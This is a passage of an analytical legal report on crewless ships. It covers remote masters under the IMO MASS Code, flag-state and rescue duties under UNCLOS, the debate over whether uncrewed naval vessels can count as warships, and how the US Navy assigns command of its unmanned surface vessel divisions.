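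The table does not account for sleep. On a conventional ship, the master remains in command while asleep, and the officer of the watch calls if something happens. Under the Code, the master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, and a remote master who goes home is in neither place. On a strict reading, remote masters must either sleep at the centre or hand over at the end of each shift. Two masters a day would mean 18 shifts and 17 handovers in nine days. If each handover took 40 minutes, the incoming masters would spend more than 11 hours in total preparing to take over.

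A looser reading would let the master stay on call at home, since IMO says only where a master "may" be. But the master should also receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times, so a master at home would presumably need a secure terminal there. Companies will need the flag state to tell them which reading applies, because the two lead to very different staffing.

### Can one person be master of several ships?

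The Code doesn't expressly allow or forbid one person to be master of several ships at once. A ship may have only one master at a time, but this doesn't limit how many ships a master may have. IMO clearly expects some centres to operate several ships, but doesn't say whether the same person may be named as master in every ship's manning document.

Suppose Brown is master of three crewless ships. If fire breaks out on one, Brown must be free to deal with it, so the other two ships need a new master. If a technician boards the second ship, its master should be aboard too, so Brown would have to give up either that ship or the other two. If somebody near the third ship sends a distress call, Brown has to decide whether to divert that ship, possibly while the first is still burning.

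The Code therefore seems to allow ships to share a master, as long as relief masters are ready to take over at short notice. A flag state could reasonably begin with two slow ships on quiet routes and one relief master on duty. A calculation that one person can handle the workload of six ships would be a poor reason to approve six, because each of these events requires a particular person to give one ship full attention.

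### The flag state's duty of control

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) makes the country where a ship is registered responsible for it. Under Article 94, that state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships flying its flag in administrative, technical and social matters. This includes jurisdiction over each ship's master, officers and crew. The state must also ensure that every ship is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers, and that the crew is appropriate in qualifications and numbers.

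One reading is that zero can be an appropriate number of crew for a ship designed to sail without one. The drafters almost certainly assumed that people would be on board, but they didn't write that the master must be. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that under the Convention a master's legal authority doesn't come from being on the bridge, and that Article 94 is about whether the arrangement produces qualified and effective control. This seems right for merchant ships. It also sets a fairly demanding standard, because a flag state can't meet it just by writing a name on a certificate.

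In the example, Norway has jurisdiction over Brown as master, but Brown works in Canada. Norwegian inspectors can't enter a building in Halifax on their own authority, whereas on the high seas a Norwegian ship and everyone aboard are under Norwegian jurisdiction. IMO has already included centres outside the flag state among the subjects it gave to a group drawn from three committees, according to its *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

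The Code deals with this mainly through certificates. A centre needs one for each ship it operates. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, issues the certificate after a survey of the centre. If Norway withdraws the Halifax certificate, it should review the ship's own certificate too. Norway can therefore stop Halifax from operating the ship without police powers in Canada. This works well for a centre that wants to stay in business, but it helps much less when Norway wants an immediate answer from a master abroad. For that, Norway would need an arrangement with Canada beforehand.

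Compliance with the Code doesn't prove compliance with Article 94. Flag states must also conform to generally accepted international regulations, and Leite Neves da Luz cautions that a voluntary code can't simply count as one. For now, flag states can use the Code as a common checklist to show that they have seriously examined the use of a master ashore.

### How an empty ship could rescue people

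Under Article 98 of UNCLOS, states must require masters to help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. A master who learns of people in distress must go to them with all possible speed, where this can reasonably be expected. If nobody is aboard, danger to the crew is not a reason to stay away. A remote master may therefore have fewer grounds for refusing than a captain at sea, while being much less able to help.

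The committee decided that crewless ships should be able to assist people in distress and should carry a rescue plan, Marine Link reported. The adopted Code places the duty to assist on the master and calls for a plan written for the particular ship.

A rescue might begin with a distress call that the ship's radio picks up and relays to the centre. The master approves a change to the voyage plan, tells the rescue authorities, and sends the ship towards the people in the water. When the ship gets close, the operators have to keep its propellers away from them and perhaps place the hull upwind to give them some shelter. The ship can also provide light and relay radio messages until a helicopter or a crewed vessel arrives. In many cases this may be all the master can reasonably do.

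Getting people out of the water is harder. IMO wants rescue equipment on board to be safe to use without a crew. A fit person could safely use a ladder or a net, but someone who is unconscious or badly chilled can't climb. An American naval boat reportedly picked up two helicopter pilots, but that doesn't show a crewless cargo ship could do the same, because aircrew usually train for survival at sea and a small boat sits close to the water. A cargo ship with high sides would need something like a powered basket that operators could lower and steer by camera, and even then somebody in the water might have to get an injured person into it.

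Survivors then need a safe place to stay until they reach land, information, and a way to talk to the remote centre. This affects the whole design of the ship. A hull with no cabins or passageways, such as the naval demonstrator Defiant, would need a shelter. Some ships put out fires by flooding a compartment with carbon dioxide, which would kill anyone sheltering there. Under the Code, fire-extinguishing systems should allow for people who may be present and give a warning on board before they activate.

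Under a literal reading of the rule about persons on board, the master should be on the ship once it has picked up survivors, because it then has people aboard. The committee can't have meant this, since the same Code provides for survivors to communicate with a remote centre. The mandatory version should include an exception for people rescued at sea, which would remove the conflict.

Leite Neves da Luz points out that appointing a master can't secure compliance with Article 98 unless the ship and centre are designed to make help possible. An owner might also leave out recovery equipment and then argue that nobody could reasonably expect more of the ship. A flag state can prevent this by refusing to approve a rescue plan that consists only of a radio call.

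### The capability gap

Brown's six minutes without a working centre are a small example of a **capability gap**, in which a person is responsible but lacks the information, time or means to act. Leite Neves da Luz thinks this describes the danger more precisely than a general "responsibility gap", because everybody knows who the master is.

He divides the master's capability into four parts. The master needs accurate and intelligible information about the ship and about why the software proposes an action. The master also needs enough time to use that information. There must be clear lines of authority between the master, the operators, the company and the centre. Finally, investigators need records that show whether the master could realistically have intervened. At 02:03 on day 7, Brown had clear authority and perhaps good records, but lacked current information and could not have acted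 on it.

The Code attaches conditions to the master's job. The people in charge should have ample time and sufficient information, and be able to check and override the software's decisions. The software should also be explainable to its users. Leite Neves da Luz takes this to mean that a master must be able to judge whether an output is reliable in the present conditions, without having to reconstruct every step of the computation. This reading is sensible, because no captain could do more than that with an ordinary radar.

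These conditions are a real improvement on appointing a master and hoping for the best, and a flag state can check most of them before the ship sails. They are weaker once something fails during the voyage. The master remains responsible "at all times", and no provision reduces that responsibility as the means of control disappear. For running the ship there is a good reason for this, because someone has to keep trying to regain control. It would be much less fair to treat the same words as a finding of blame. (The Code doesn't settle liability.)

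The rule on transfers probably gives masters their best protection. Clarke can use it to insist on more time before accepting command. But it doesn't expressly give an incoming master the right to refuse, and each delay leaves the outgoing master in command for longer, perhaps at the end of a long shift. A company could solve both problems in its procedures by giving the incoming master an explicit right to refuse and keeping a third master on call.

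Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, makes a different objection, working from a late draft. She argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, so it is doubtful whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the adopted definition says that an autonomous system determines its actions without human intervention under specified conditions, so a person can still step in when those conditions end. Her objection has more force against the demand that people always be prepared to take over, because an operator who must be ready at every moment gains little from the autonomy.

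The number of voyages without accidents would be a poor measure of the capability gap. Leite Neves da Luz suggests using the experience-building phase to test transfers between centres, weak links, alerts from several ships at once and attempts to override the software under time pressure. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine operation. Companies have the least reason to report these events, so the committee's reporting rules will matter a great deal.

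### Seafarers and the first national experience

Shipmasters' own views of the new rules are hard to find in the published reactions. *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), a notice from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), repeats IMO's announcement almost word for word and adds no opinion, so it is not evidence of approval.

The strongest recorded statement in the committee on behalf of seafarers came from the government of the Cook Islands. It objected that the draft paid too little attention to the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers affected, particularly those from developing countries. Other delegations wanted clear roles and effective human oversight in every mode of operation. Officers and other crew may have different interests. The Code keeps a master for every ship and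 calls for remote operators to have qualifications at least equal to those under STCW, so some officers could move ashore. It has no similar provision for deckhands or cooks, and if one master can command several ships, there will be fewer posts for masters too.

Norway has some of the most advanced merchant operations, but they fall largely outside the Code's scope. Reach Remote 1 is far below the 500-ton threshold, and Marit doesn't make international voyages. Norway can still apply the Code's rules to such ships. If it does, Marit's master could move ashore only once the last two people had left the ship, so the master's move would also depend on the approval the ship's owners are waiting for to let those two leave.

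Japan is testing a larger system in the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project. It told IMO that this stage uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, and aims to lay the technical, regulatory and operational foundations for commercial service. Singapore is at an earlier stage, with trials planned in its port waters, according to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026). With two centres, the Japanese project could measure how long a new master needs before taking command and how often a transfer goes wrong, and test whether one master can cope when two of the four vessels need help. Those results would be more useful to the drafters of the mandatory Code than another count of miles sailed.

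## Whether a warship can lawfully have no crew

The MASS Code's rules for a master ashore don't cover warships, so a navy that wants nobody aboard must start from the definition of a warship in Article 29 of UNCLOS. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces and bear "the external marks distinguishing such ships of its nationality". A commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list must command it. It must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

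Most of the argument is about the word "manned". If it means people have to be on board, Seahawk and Defiant can't be warships while they sail empty, however many officers watch them from elsewhere. The US Navy could still own and sail them, but they would have no right of their own to do some of the things warships do in wartime.

### Why the definition mentions a crew

Until the mid-19th century, governments at war commissioned private shipowners to attack enemy ships. According to Imura's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, these privateers were not always under government control, and some abused their rights. States abolished the practice in the Paris Declaration of 1856.

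Navies still used merchant ships in war, though, and an armed merchant ship looks much like a privateer. Hague Convention VII of 1907 therefore set conditions for converting a merchant ship into a warship. The ship had to be under the state's authority and carry its marks, its commander had to be a commissioned officer, and its crew had to be under military discipline. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas made these conditions the general definition of a warship, which Article 29 largely repeats. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, see little doubt that the conditions are now customary law. If so, they also bind the United States, which has not joined UNCLOS.

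The conditions on command and crew were meant to keep private fighters out. Petrig (2021), in *Unmanned offender and enforcer vessels and the multi-dimensional concept of ‘ship’*, quotes the legal scholar Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg as saying that they reserve the rights of a party to a war for members of regular armed forces who are responsible to the flag state. Nobody in 1907 had to decide whether a disciplined crew could be ashore. The 1907 rule on crews covered only discipline, and later treaties added the words "manned by". Imura cites work on this difference to support his view that physical presence is not the main point of Article 29.

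### Testing a crewless vessel against the four conditions

UNCLOS uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither. Schmitt and Goddard found signs that the drafters had crewed ships in mind, such as the requirement in Article 94 for a master and officers, but thought it too early for a firm conclusion. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, argue that the Convention leaves the definition to the flag state, because Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for granting nationality. Other states would then have to accept it. To show that old treaty words can cover new things, they cite a case in which the International Court of Justice read "commerce" in an 1858 treaty to include tourism.

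Countries define a ship differently. Under Dutch law, almost anything built to float can be a ship. The US Supreme Court asks whether a reasonable observer would think the object was designed to carry people or things over water, and German case law excludes craft of insignificant size. A three-metre surveillance craft that looks like a surfboard might therefore be a ship in one country and a piece of equipment in another. Petrig quotes Craig Allen's view that no single yes or no can settle whether uncrewed craft are ships. His remark is about ships in general, so it doesn't show which side he takes in the debate about warships.

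A vessel of Seahawk's size is an easier case. Britain registered its first uncrewed vessel in November 2017, and Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* that it registered 23 in 2021.

The requirement for external marks causes little difficulty, because a crewless vessel can fly a naval ensign or have one painted on its hull. The requirement of "belonging to the armed forces" is less clear. *From technology to law*, a recent study of sea drones, notes that the state might have to own the vessel, control it, or merely be responsible for it. The difference could matter if a navy leases a vessel from its builder.

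No treaty defines command either. *From technology to law* finds nothing in several military and everyday definitions that requires commanders to be in the same place as what they command, and it accepts a remote officer. Schmitt and Goddard thought this stretched the notion of command. The paper seems right, since an admiral commands many ships from aboard one of them. Software can't be the commander, because only a person can hold an officer's commission. Imura adds that commanders must be aware of the operations under their command, which is doubtful if software chooses the vessel's actions unsupervised.

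Having people on the bridge is not enough to meet the last condition. Lawfare reported that the US Navy's Ranger and Mariner each had a civilian master mariner on the bridge, and asked how this affected their legal status. A civilian master can't be the commissioned officer whom Article 29 requires, and civilians are not normally under armed forces discipline. Contractor staff steering the ship from an office would not meet the requirements for the same reason. On any reading of the article, a navy has to put uniformed people in charge of the vessel, and the remaining dispute is about where they must be.

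### The strict and functional readings

Schmitt and Goddard argued in 2017 that, on the plain words of the definition, a vessel with nobody aboard is not manned and so can't be a warship, even if it is a ship. They allowed that the criteria might soften with time. *From technology to law* accepts remote command but still treats a crew on board as decisive, because a warship expresses the sovereignty of its state and an empty one may be no more than an armed hull. According to Petrig, Simon McKenzie reads the definition in much the same way, and Rob McLaughlin leans the same way.

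Imura, a legal adviser in Japan's navy, holds the functional reading. Because the rule's history concerns privateers, he takes its purpose to be discipline, and he accepts a disciplined crew ashore if it steers the vessel or supervises it with the power to intervene. Heintschel von Heinegg also thinks an uncrewed craft could be a warship if the people controlling it are under regular armed forces discipline. Petrig reports that views are split and, without taking a side, recommends looking at the particular craft and the purpose of the rule.

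Veal and colleagues take a position in between. They think a crewless vessel is, at first glance, probably not "manned", but they would allow some flexibility for remote control, where an officer ashore can have nearly the same control as one on the bridge. People exercise all their control over a pre-programmed vessel before it sails, so Veal and colleagues think calling such a vessel "manned" stretches the wording too far. Imura also excludes vessels whose decisions no human supervises.

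The law of air warfare can support either side of the argument. Veal and colleagues cite a manual from a Harvard research programme, under which a military aircraft may be "controlled, manned or pre-programmed" by a crew under military discipline. Drones can therefore count as military aircraft, though private combatants are no more allowed in the air than at sea. But the other two terms would hardly have been needed if "manned" already covered them. Article 29 uses only "manned", so it may not cover ships that are remotely controlled or pre-programmed.

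On the strict reading, *From technology to law* would accept a vessel as a warship even if its only crew were there to operate the guns. Two sailors aboard with no control over where the vessel goes would then be enough, but twenty sailors ashore who control everything would not. That is hard to defend if the purpose is to ensure that regular forces do the fighting. Petrig's concern that a flag state loses control over a merchant master who works abroad is also weaker here, because sailors generally stay under their navy's discipline wherever it posts them. The better defence of the strict reading is that it draws a clear line. *From technology to law* warns that without one, states could classify uncrewed systems at will.

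The functional reading is also awkward when the link to the vessel fails. If the vessel is a warship because it is supervised, an enemy could perhaps remove that status by jamming the link. A more workable test would be how the navy normally controls the vessel, but a navy could then claim warship status for a vessel that has been out of contact for days, which is close to the unsupervised case that even Imura rejects.

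On balance, the strict reading is closer to the treaty's wording, but the functional reading fits its purpose better, at least for a vessel that uniformed people are actually supervising. Treaty interpretation considers both wording and purpose, so the functional reading is a respectable argument, though not yet settled law.

### What depends on the answer

Only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea in an international armed conflict. These rights include attacking the enemy, stopping and searching merchant ships, capturing them, and enforcing a blockade. The US Navy accepts this rule in its handbook, as the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* points out. A vessel can have many other privileges without being a warship. The table compares three possible classifications of a crewless naval vessel.

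| Right or protection | Warship | Other government ship | Weapon or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in wartime | Yes | No | No right of its own, but the state may use it to attack |
| Visit and capture merchant ships in wartime | Yes | No | No, but it may help a warship do so |
| Seize a pirate ship in peacetime | Yes | Yes, if clearly marked and authorised | No right of its own |
| Immunity from other states in peacetime | Yes | Yes, on non-commercial service | Disputed, but probably yes as state property |
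| Innocent passage through another state's territorial sea | Yes, though states differ over warships | Yes | No |

Some of these rights would be hard to exercise with a crewless vessel, even if it had them. Searching a merchant ship normally means going aboard to look at its papers and cargo. Veal and colleagues imagine a remotely controlled vessel carrying out inspections, with qualified people ashore speaking through it. Those people could order a ship to stop over a loudspeaker, but they couldn't open its containers that way.

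A vessel must be a ship, but need not be a warship, to have the right of innocent passage. During passage it must keep moving without unnecessary delay, and may not practise with weapons or collect information to the coastal state's prejudice. Underwater vehicles must surface and show their flag. *From technology to law* argues that a vessel that is legally a weapon has no right of passage, and that its mere presence could violate the coastal state's sovereignty. A navy that calls its vessel a weapon in wartime may therefore have trouble sending it through a neutral state's waters to reach the fighting.

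Classifying a vessel as a warship also affects the legal consequences if another state destroys it. An attack on a warship can, depending on the circumstances, be an "armed attack" that permits self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. According to *From technology to law*, force against a drone that counts as a weapon rather than a warship would not in itself reach that level, though it might still be unlawful. Rival navies therefore have some reason to be careful about using the word "warship", because the loss of a cheap boat is easier to overlook if it hasn't been called one.

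### Immunity and the glider that China seized in 2016

On 15 December 2016 Chinese forces took an American underwater glider out of the water about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The survey vessel USNS Bowditch had been using it to measure things like salinity, temperature and the speed of sound. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States", and China called it an unidentified "device". China returned it about five days later, and neither government conceded the legal point.

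Sovereign immunity means that other states may not board, seize or interfere with the vessel. The Pentagon could claim this immunity for the glider without calling it a warship. Article 95 of the Convention gives warships immunity on the high seas, and Article 96 gives the same immunity to ships that a state uses only on government non-commercial service. Article 96 does not require a crew. If a crewless naval vessel is a ship at all, it can therefore have essentially the same immunity as a destroyer in peacetime, even on the strict reading of Article 29.

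China called the glider a "device" to dispute the earlier step, that it was a ship. If it was not a ship, any immunity must have another legal basis. Schmitt and Goddard compare two naval manuals on this point. Under the German manual (2002), an unmanned system has immunity to the extent that a ship with immunity controls it. Under the American manual (2007), it has immunity regardless of what launched it, apparently because it is state property. They think the American position is sound as long as the system belongs to the state and does only non-commercial work. Veal and colleagues are less certain that other states would recognise a flag state's exclusive rights over mere devices, and warn that without such recognition any navy could interfere with the devices.

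Either manual would probably have protected the glider, because a US government vessel was operating it. The manuals differ on craft that operate independently of any ship. The Saildrone boats that Iran seized in 2022 would be an example if their controllers were ashore.

In wartime, this immunity does not protect a military drone from the enemy. An opposing navy may attack it or capture it as booty whatever its legal status, so the useful question is what the drone itself is allowed to do.

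### The vessel as a weapon

If an armed crewless vessel isn't a warship, the main alternative is to treat it as a means of warfare, the legal term for weapons and weapon systems. Like a torpedo, a sea drone would then have no rights of its own and would not need them, because the state using it has them.

The state then has to review it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Goddard regard the duty to review weapons as also part of customary law. It is disputed whether states outside the treaty must also review tactics.

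Even if a drone boat carries an approved torpedo, reviewers have to assess its sensors, weapon, software and link to any human operator as one system, for the waters where the navy plans to use it. Visibility, temperature and salinity may affect whether the system can tell a warship from a ferry. Using a system approved for empty ocean could still be unlawful in a particular attack. Schmitt and Goddard give the example of sending a boat that can't distinguish warships from civilian vessels into a port that both use.

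Old treaties on mines and torpedoes may also apply by analogy. Under Hague Convention VIII of 1907, a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour of its user losing control of it, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. *From technology to law* proposes that future law similarly require a fully crewless drone to neutralise itself within an hour of losing contact. This would be good for shipping, but it conflicts with the naval fallback, in which the vessel carries on in radio silence through days of jamming. Drafters could probably reconcile the two by requiring the vessel to disarm its weapons but letting it sail on, though a navy that expects jamming would dislike that too.

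*From technology to law* treats "warship" and "means of warfare" as mutually exclusive, which seems too neat. Putting guns on a destroyer doesn't stop it being a warship, and its state still has to review new weapons aboard. An armed crewless vessel that passed the functional test would need a review of its targeting system for the same reason. (Who must decide to fire is a separate matter.)

If a drone boat is classified as a weapon, the legal question concerns the ship that launches it. A warship may send a drone boat to inspect a merchant ship's hull or watch a blockade line, just as it may send a small boat with a boarding party. In law, the warship is exercising the right to do these things. Schmitt and Goddard add that the warship must have enough control over the drone for this to be true in fact. Seahawk can plausibly work as an extension of the carrier group it sails with. The argument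 is much weaker for a similar vessel that patrols alone a thousand miles away and stops ships on its own.

The launching ship must also have belligerent rights itself, and a merchant ship can't acquire them by carrying drones. An enemy merchant ship that launched attack drones would be taking part in the war and could become a lawful target. Even a warship may not launch or recover military devices during innocent passage. In an international strait, where ships may proceed in their normal mode, a warship can arguably use drones for its own security as it would use a helicopter.

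### What navies claim and do

The United States has the clearest position. Its 2007 handbook for naval commanders called uncrewed systems "other naval craft". The 2022 edition, which *From technology to law* quotes, states that "Warships may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated". It also allows the Navy to give an uncrewed system the prefix USS, used for commissioned American warships, if the system has a commissioned officer in command and a disciplined crew "by remote or other means".

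The Newport Manual, written by scholars from six countries, takes a similar view of warships in general. Just Security's *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare Facilitates Interoperability* presents it as a restatement based on the practice of major maritime powers, and the scholars said in Defense One (2023) that it describes the law as it is, not as it should be. That is a strong claim on this point, because Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports "considerable opposition" to counting certain uncrewed systems as warships when another group of experts met to update the San Remo Manual, an older and widely cited guide to the same law.

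Other navies have not gone as far. Australia's naval classification manual puts remote and autonomous systems under "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Fletcher and colleagues show that Britain, Canada and New Zealand also treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. This status helps with passage and immunity, but it does little to establish that a craft meets Article 29's definition of a warship, because civilian craft such as fishing boats are also vessels.

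Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, state practice counts towards interpreting a treaty when it establishes the agreement of the parties. The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, so American practice cannot by itself establish that agreement, but it can still help to form customary law if enough other states follow it.

Most of the combat involving crewless vessels since 2022 has taken place in the Black Sea, but it has added little to the law. Ukraine usually calls its Magura boats naval drones, strike drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has classified them as warships or even registered them as ships. The Newport Manual treats the explosive, expendable boats of both sides as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 doesn't make a vessel's status depend on whether it is expendable. The category is also becoming less clear, since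 media reports in 2025 credited two types of Magura with shooting down a Russian helicopter and a fighter jet, attacks that don't require the boat to destroy itself.

Ukraine's choice of words is weak evidence for the strict reading, because Ukraine has had no need to claim warship status for the boats. It uses them to attack Russian forces, which a state may do with a weapon. A better test would come if a navy used a crewless vessel on its own to stop and capture a neutral merchant ship, because the merchant ship's flag state would have a concrete reason to object.

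## How navies assign command of crewless vessels

Article 29 requires a commissioned officer to command a warship, but it doesn't require a separate officer for each one. As far as its public notices show, the US Navy doesn't appoint one for each crewless vessel. It assigns the vessels to small units of sailors, and a junior officer commands each unit and whatever vessels it is running at the time.

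### Squadrons, divisions and lieutenants

In May 2022 the US Navy founded Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One in San Diego to experiment with crewless vessels and promote them within the fleet, according to Seapower's *Navy Establishes Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One*. The division grew into Squadron 1, which works from Port Hueneme, California. Williams (2025), in *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One Holds Change of Command Ceremony*, lists its prototypes as Mariner, Ranger, Sea Hunter and Seahawk. The squadron tests them, brings them into fleet operations and advises the Navy's leaders on future systems. In May 2024 the Navy added Squadron 3 for small boats, according to The Coronado News' *squadron established to oversee fleet of unmanned surface vessels* (2024).

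Each squadron has several USV divisions, which are separate units with their own commanding officers. On an ordinary warship, a division is a section of the crew, run by a junior officer called a division officer. Alfaro (2026), in *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31, 32, 33 Assume Command*, describes a ceremony in January 2026 at which three lieutenants took command of new divisions and reported to the head of Squadron 3.

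| Unit | Rank of its commanding officer in 2026 | Vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Squadron 1 | Commander | Medium USVs |
| Division 11 | Lieutenant | Overlord ships |
| Division 12 | Lieutenant | Ranger and Sea Hunter, under its first commanding officer |
| Division 13 | – | Seahawk |
| Squadron 3 | Commander | Small USVs |
| Divisions 31, 32 and 33 | Lieutenant | Small USVs |

Division 12's first commanding officer, Chris Rodman, led the team that operated Ranger and Sea Hunter and also supported the sea trials of Defiant (Davidson, 2026, *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour*). Ranger is one of the Overlord ships, which Division 11 was bringing into fleet exercises at about the same time. The two divisions may have shared Ranger, or each may have run different Overlord ships. Either way, an officer seems less closely tied to a particular ship than on a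 destroyer.

Command of small boats may be looser still. In January 2026 Zita Ballinger Fletcher reported in Military Times that the Navy's stock of small USVs had grown from four to hundreds during 2025. If there were 300, split evenly among the three new divisions, each lieutenant would command 100 boats. Nobody can supervise that many at sea, but an officer can answer for them if most are in storage, much as an officer answers for a stock of missiles.

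The Navy describes the job in nearly the same words each time. Davidson (2026), in *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony*, describes the division commander's task as developing new tactics, techniques and procedures for using crewless vessels, their payloads and their autonomy with the surface fleet. That sounds more like running a trials unit than commanding a ship, and it leaves out safe navigation, the lookout and help for people in distress. But the Navy calls these lieutenants commanding officers, so the "absolute" responsibility in its regulations presumably applies to them too.

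A destroyer's captain normally holds the rank of commander, two above lieutenant, and commands one ship and lives aboard it. A division's commanding officer has a much smaller team and several vessels, and may be far away from all of them. Looking after people is the part of the job that changes least. In January, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who heads the Pacific Fleet's surface force, gave the three new lieutenants this advice about their sailors: "Be visible, be consistent, and be accountable".

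### Seahawk and the Theodore Roosevelt group

Navies usually divide authority over a ship between two lines of command. One, which American doctrine calls administrative control, provides the crew, training and repairs. The other, operational control, decides what the ship does and may delegate tactical control, a narrower power to direct the ship's movements for a particular task. According to Alfaro, the surface force's mission is to "man, train, and equip" ships for the fleet commanders who use them. On a destroyer, the captain answers to both lines and can tell the admiral that an engine is overheating and the ship should slow down.

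Seahawk has no captain aboard, so somebody elsewhere has to bring the two lines together. Photo captions from April 2026 suggest how this worked in training, five days after the vessel joined the operating fleet. Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, identifies a sailor from Division 13 steering Seahawk with a local remote-control system. Another Plummer caption from the same day places members of Destroyer Squadron 23 aboard the carrier, training with the division. A destroyer squadron's staff normally directs the ships that escort a carrier. The division therefore probably ran the vessel while the staff told it where to go, although the captions don't confirm this and the Navy may have changed the arrangement for the deployment.

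Leidos's own account makes this slightly less clear. The Straits Times cites the company as saying that personnel from the Roosevelt operated Seahawk during the 2026 RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii. ExecutiveBiz, also citing the company, reports that Sea Hunter was the only medium USV in that exercise. At least one of these claims must be wrong. If the carrier's personnel did operate Seahawk, at RIMPAC or elsewhere, the strike group was doing some of the division's work as well as setting the tasks.

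Sources also differ on whether the Navy has named the vessel on the October deployment. Shephard reports that the Navy has disclosed neither the vessel nor its payload, and The Straits Times relied on an unnamed person to identify it. Yet Fletcher reported that Captain Garrett Miller, whose Surface Development Group One is responsible for getting these vessels into service, told Defense News in January that Seahawk would join a carrier strike group. The Navy's April captions also named Seahawk together with the Roosevelt group. So the Navy had named the vessel in advance, but acting secretary Hung Cao apparently didn't repeat the name when he announced the deployment. There is little reason to doubt that the vessel is Seahawk.

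Having one group run a vessel and another assign its tasks will cause trouble when the two want different things. In Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute points out that Seahawk is slower than the carrier, so the Navy needs tactics to avoid leaving it behind. Miller made a similar point at a conference in April, saying that the vessel has to keep up and "can't be an anchor", according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment*.

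Suppose the carrier is 10 knots faster than Seahawk and has to leave in a hurry, so that after 12 hours Seahawk is 120 nautical miles behind. The staff wants it to follow at full speed, but the division has seen a temperature reading that suggests it should slow down. The division's commanding officer is a lieutenant, while a destroyer squadron is usually headed by a captain, three ranks higher. On a destroyer, the person objecting would at least be the ship's captain, who could see the damage firsthand. Without a written rule for such disputes, the lieutenant is responsible for the vessel but the staff has most of the authority over it. It would help to have a rule that lets the division refuse an order on grounds of safety or machinery, with a right of appeal to the squadron.

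The Navy hasn't settled the wider structure either. Breaking Defense reports that in February 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, described an "unmanned dilemma" about how to organise these systems and said he wasn't ready to publish a strategy. He has suggested a single commander for robotic systems in the air, on the surface and underwater. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, replied that it may be better to leave the systems with the existing communities, so that ordinary ship and aircraft crews get used to them. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Navy to confirm that it has a concept of operations before it accepts a USV.

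The Navy formally created a new centre for robotic and autonomous systems on 24 September, according to Singsit's *US Navy forms RASWDC to expedite autonomous tech integration* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center* explains that the centre will test equipment and develop tactics, but won't take command of existing units or absorb their responsibilities. Developing tactics is also the main duty the Navy gives its division commanders, so someone will have to decide how they and the centre divide the work. In Breaking Defense's *Navy to experiment with tailored force pairing with Theodore Roosevelt deployment* (2026), McLane talks of repeating the experiment with every strike group, which would leave little time to make that decision.

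### When the controlling ship is sunk or silent

If a destroyer's captain dies, the executive officer takes over. This succession is fairly simple because the executive officer is on the same ship, knows roughly what the captain knew, and can reach the same controls. With a crewless vessel, command of the division, the power to set tasks and the means of sending orders may be in different places. No public account of the Roosevelt deployment seems to explain what happens if one of them is lost.

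Suppose a destroyer carries the control console and staff on the carrier set the tasks. This example is enough to show how the problem changes from case to case.

| Event | Who commands the division | Who sets the vessel's tasks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The destroyer sinks while the lieutenant is ashore | The same lieutenant | The same staff | A console within reach |
| The destroyer sinks with the lieutenant aboard | The next officer in the division, or one the squadron appoints | The same staff | A console, and the lieutenant's knowledge of the vessel |
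| The carrier sinks with the staff aboard | The same lieutenant | Whoever takes over the strike group | A record of the vessel's latest orders |
| The destroyer is afloat but silent | The same lieutenant | The same staff | A way to tell silence from loss |

Navies can mostly deal with the cases with a sunken ship by preparing for them. *The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024) reports that in late 2023 the Navy tried controlling its prototypes both from a centre at Port Hueneme and from another Navy ship in the region. A second control station is therefore feasible, but it needs trained people, the codes that make the vessel accept its orders, and a recent copy of the vessel's instructions. A sailor with a local control set might be able to steer the vessel before any of this is ready, but would not have command of it and would still need an officer to give the orders.

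Command is harder to assign when the destroyer controlling the crewless vessel Seahawk goes silent. The destroyer may have switched off its transmitters to hide, in which case its crew still expect to resume control. If a cruiser takes over after 20 minutes, the two ships may soon be sending Seahawk different orders, but if other ships wait a day, nobody directs Seahawk in the meantime.

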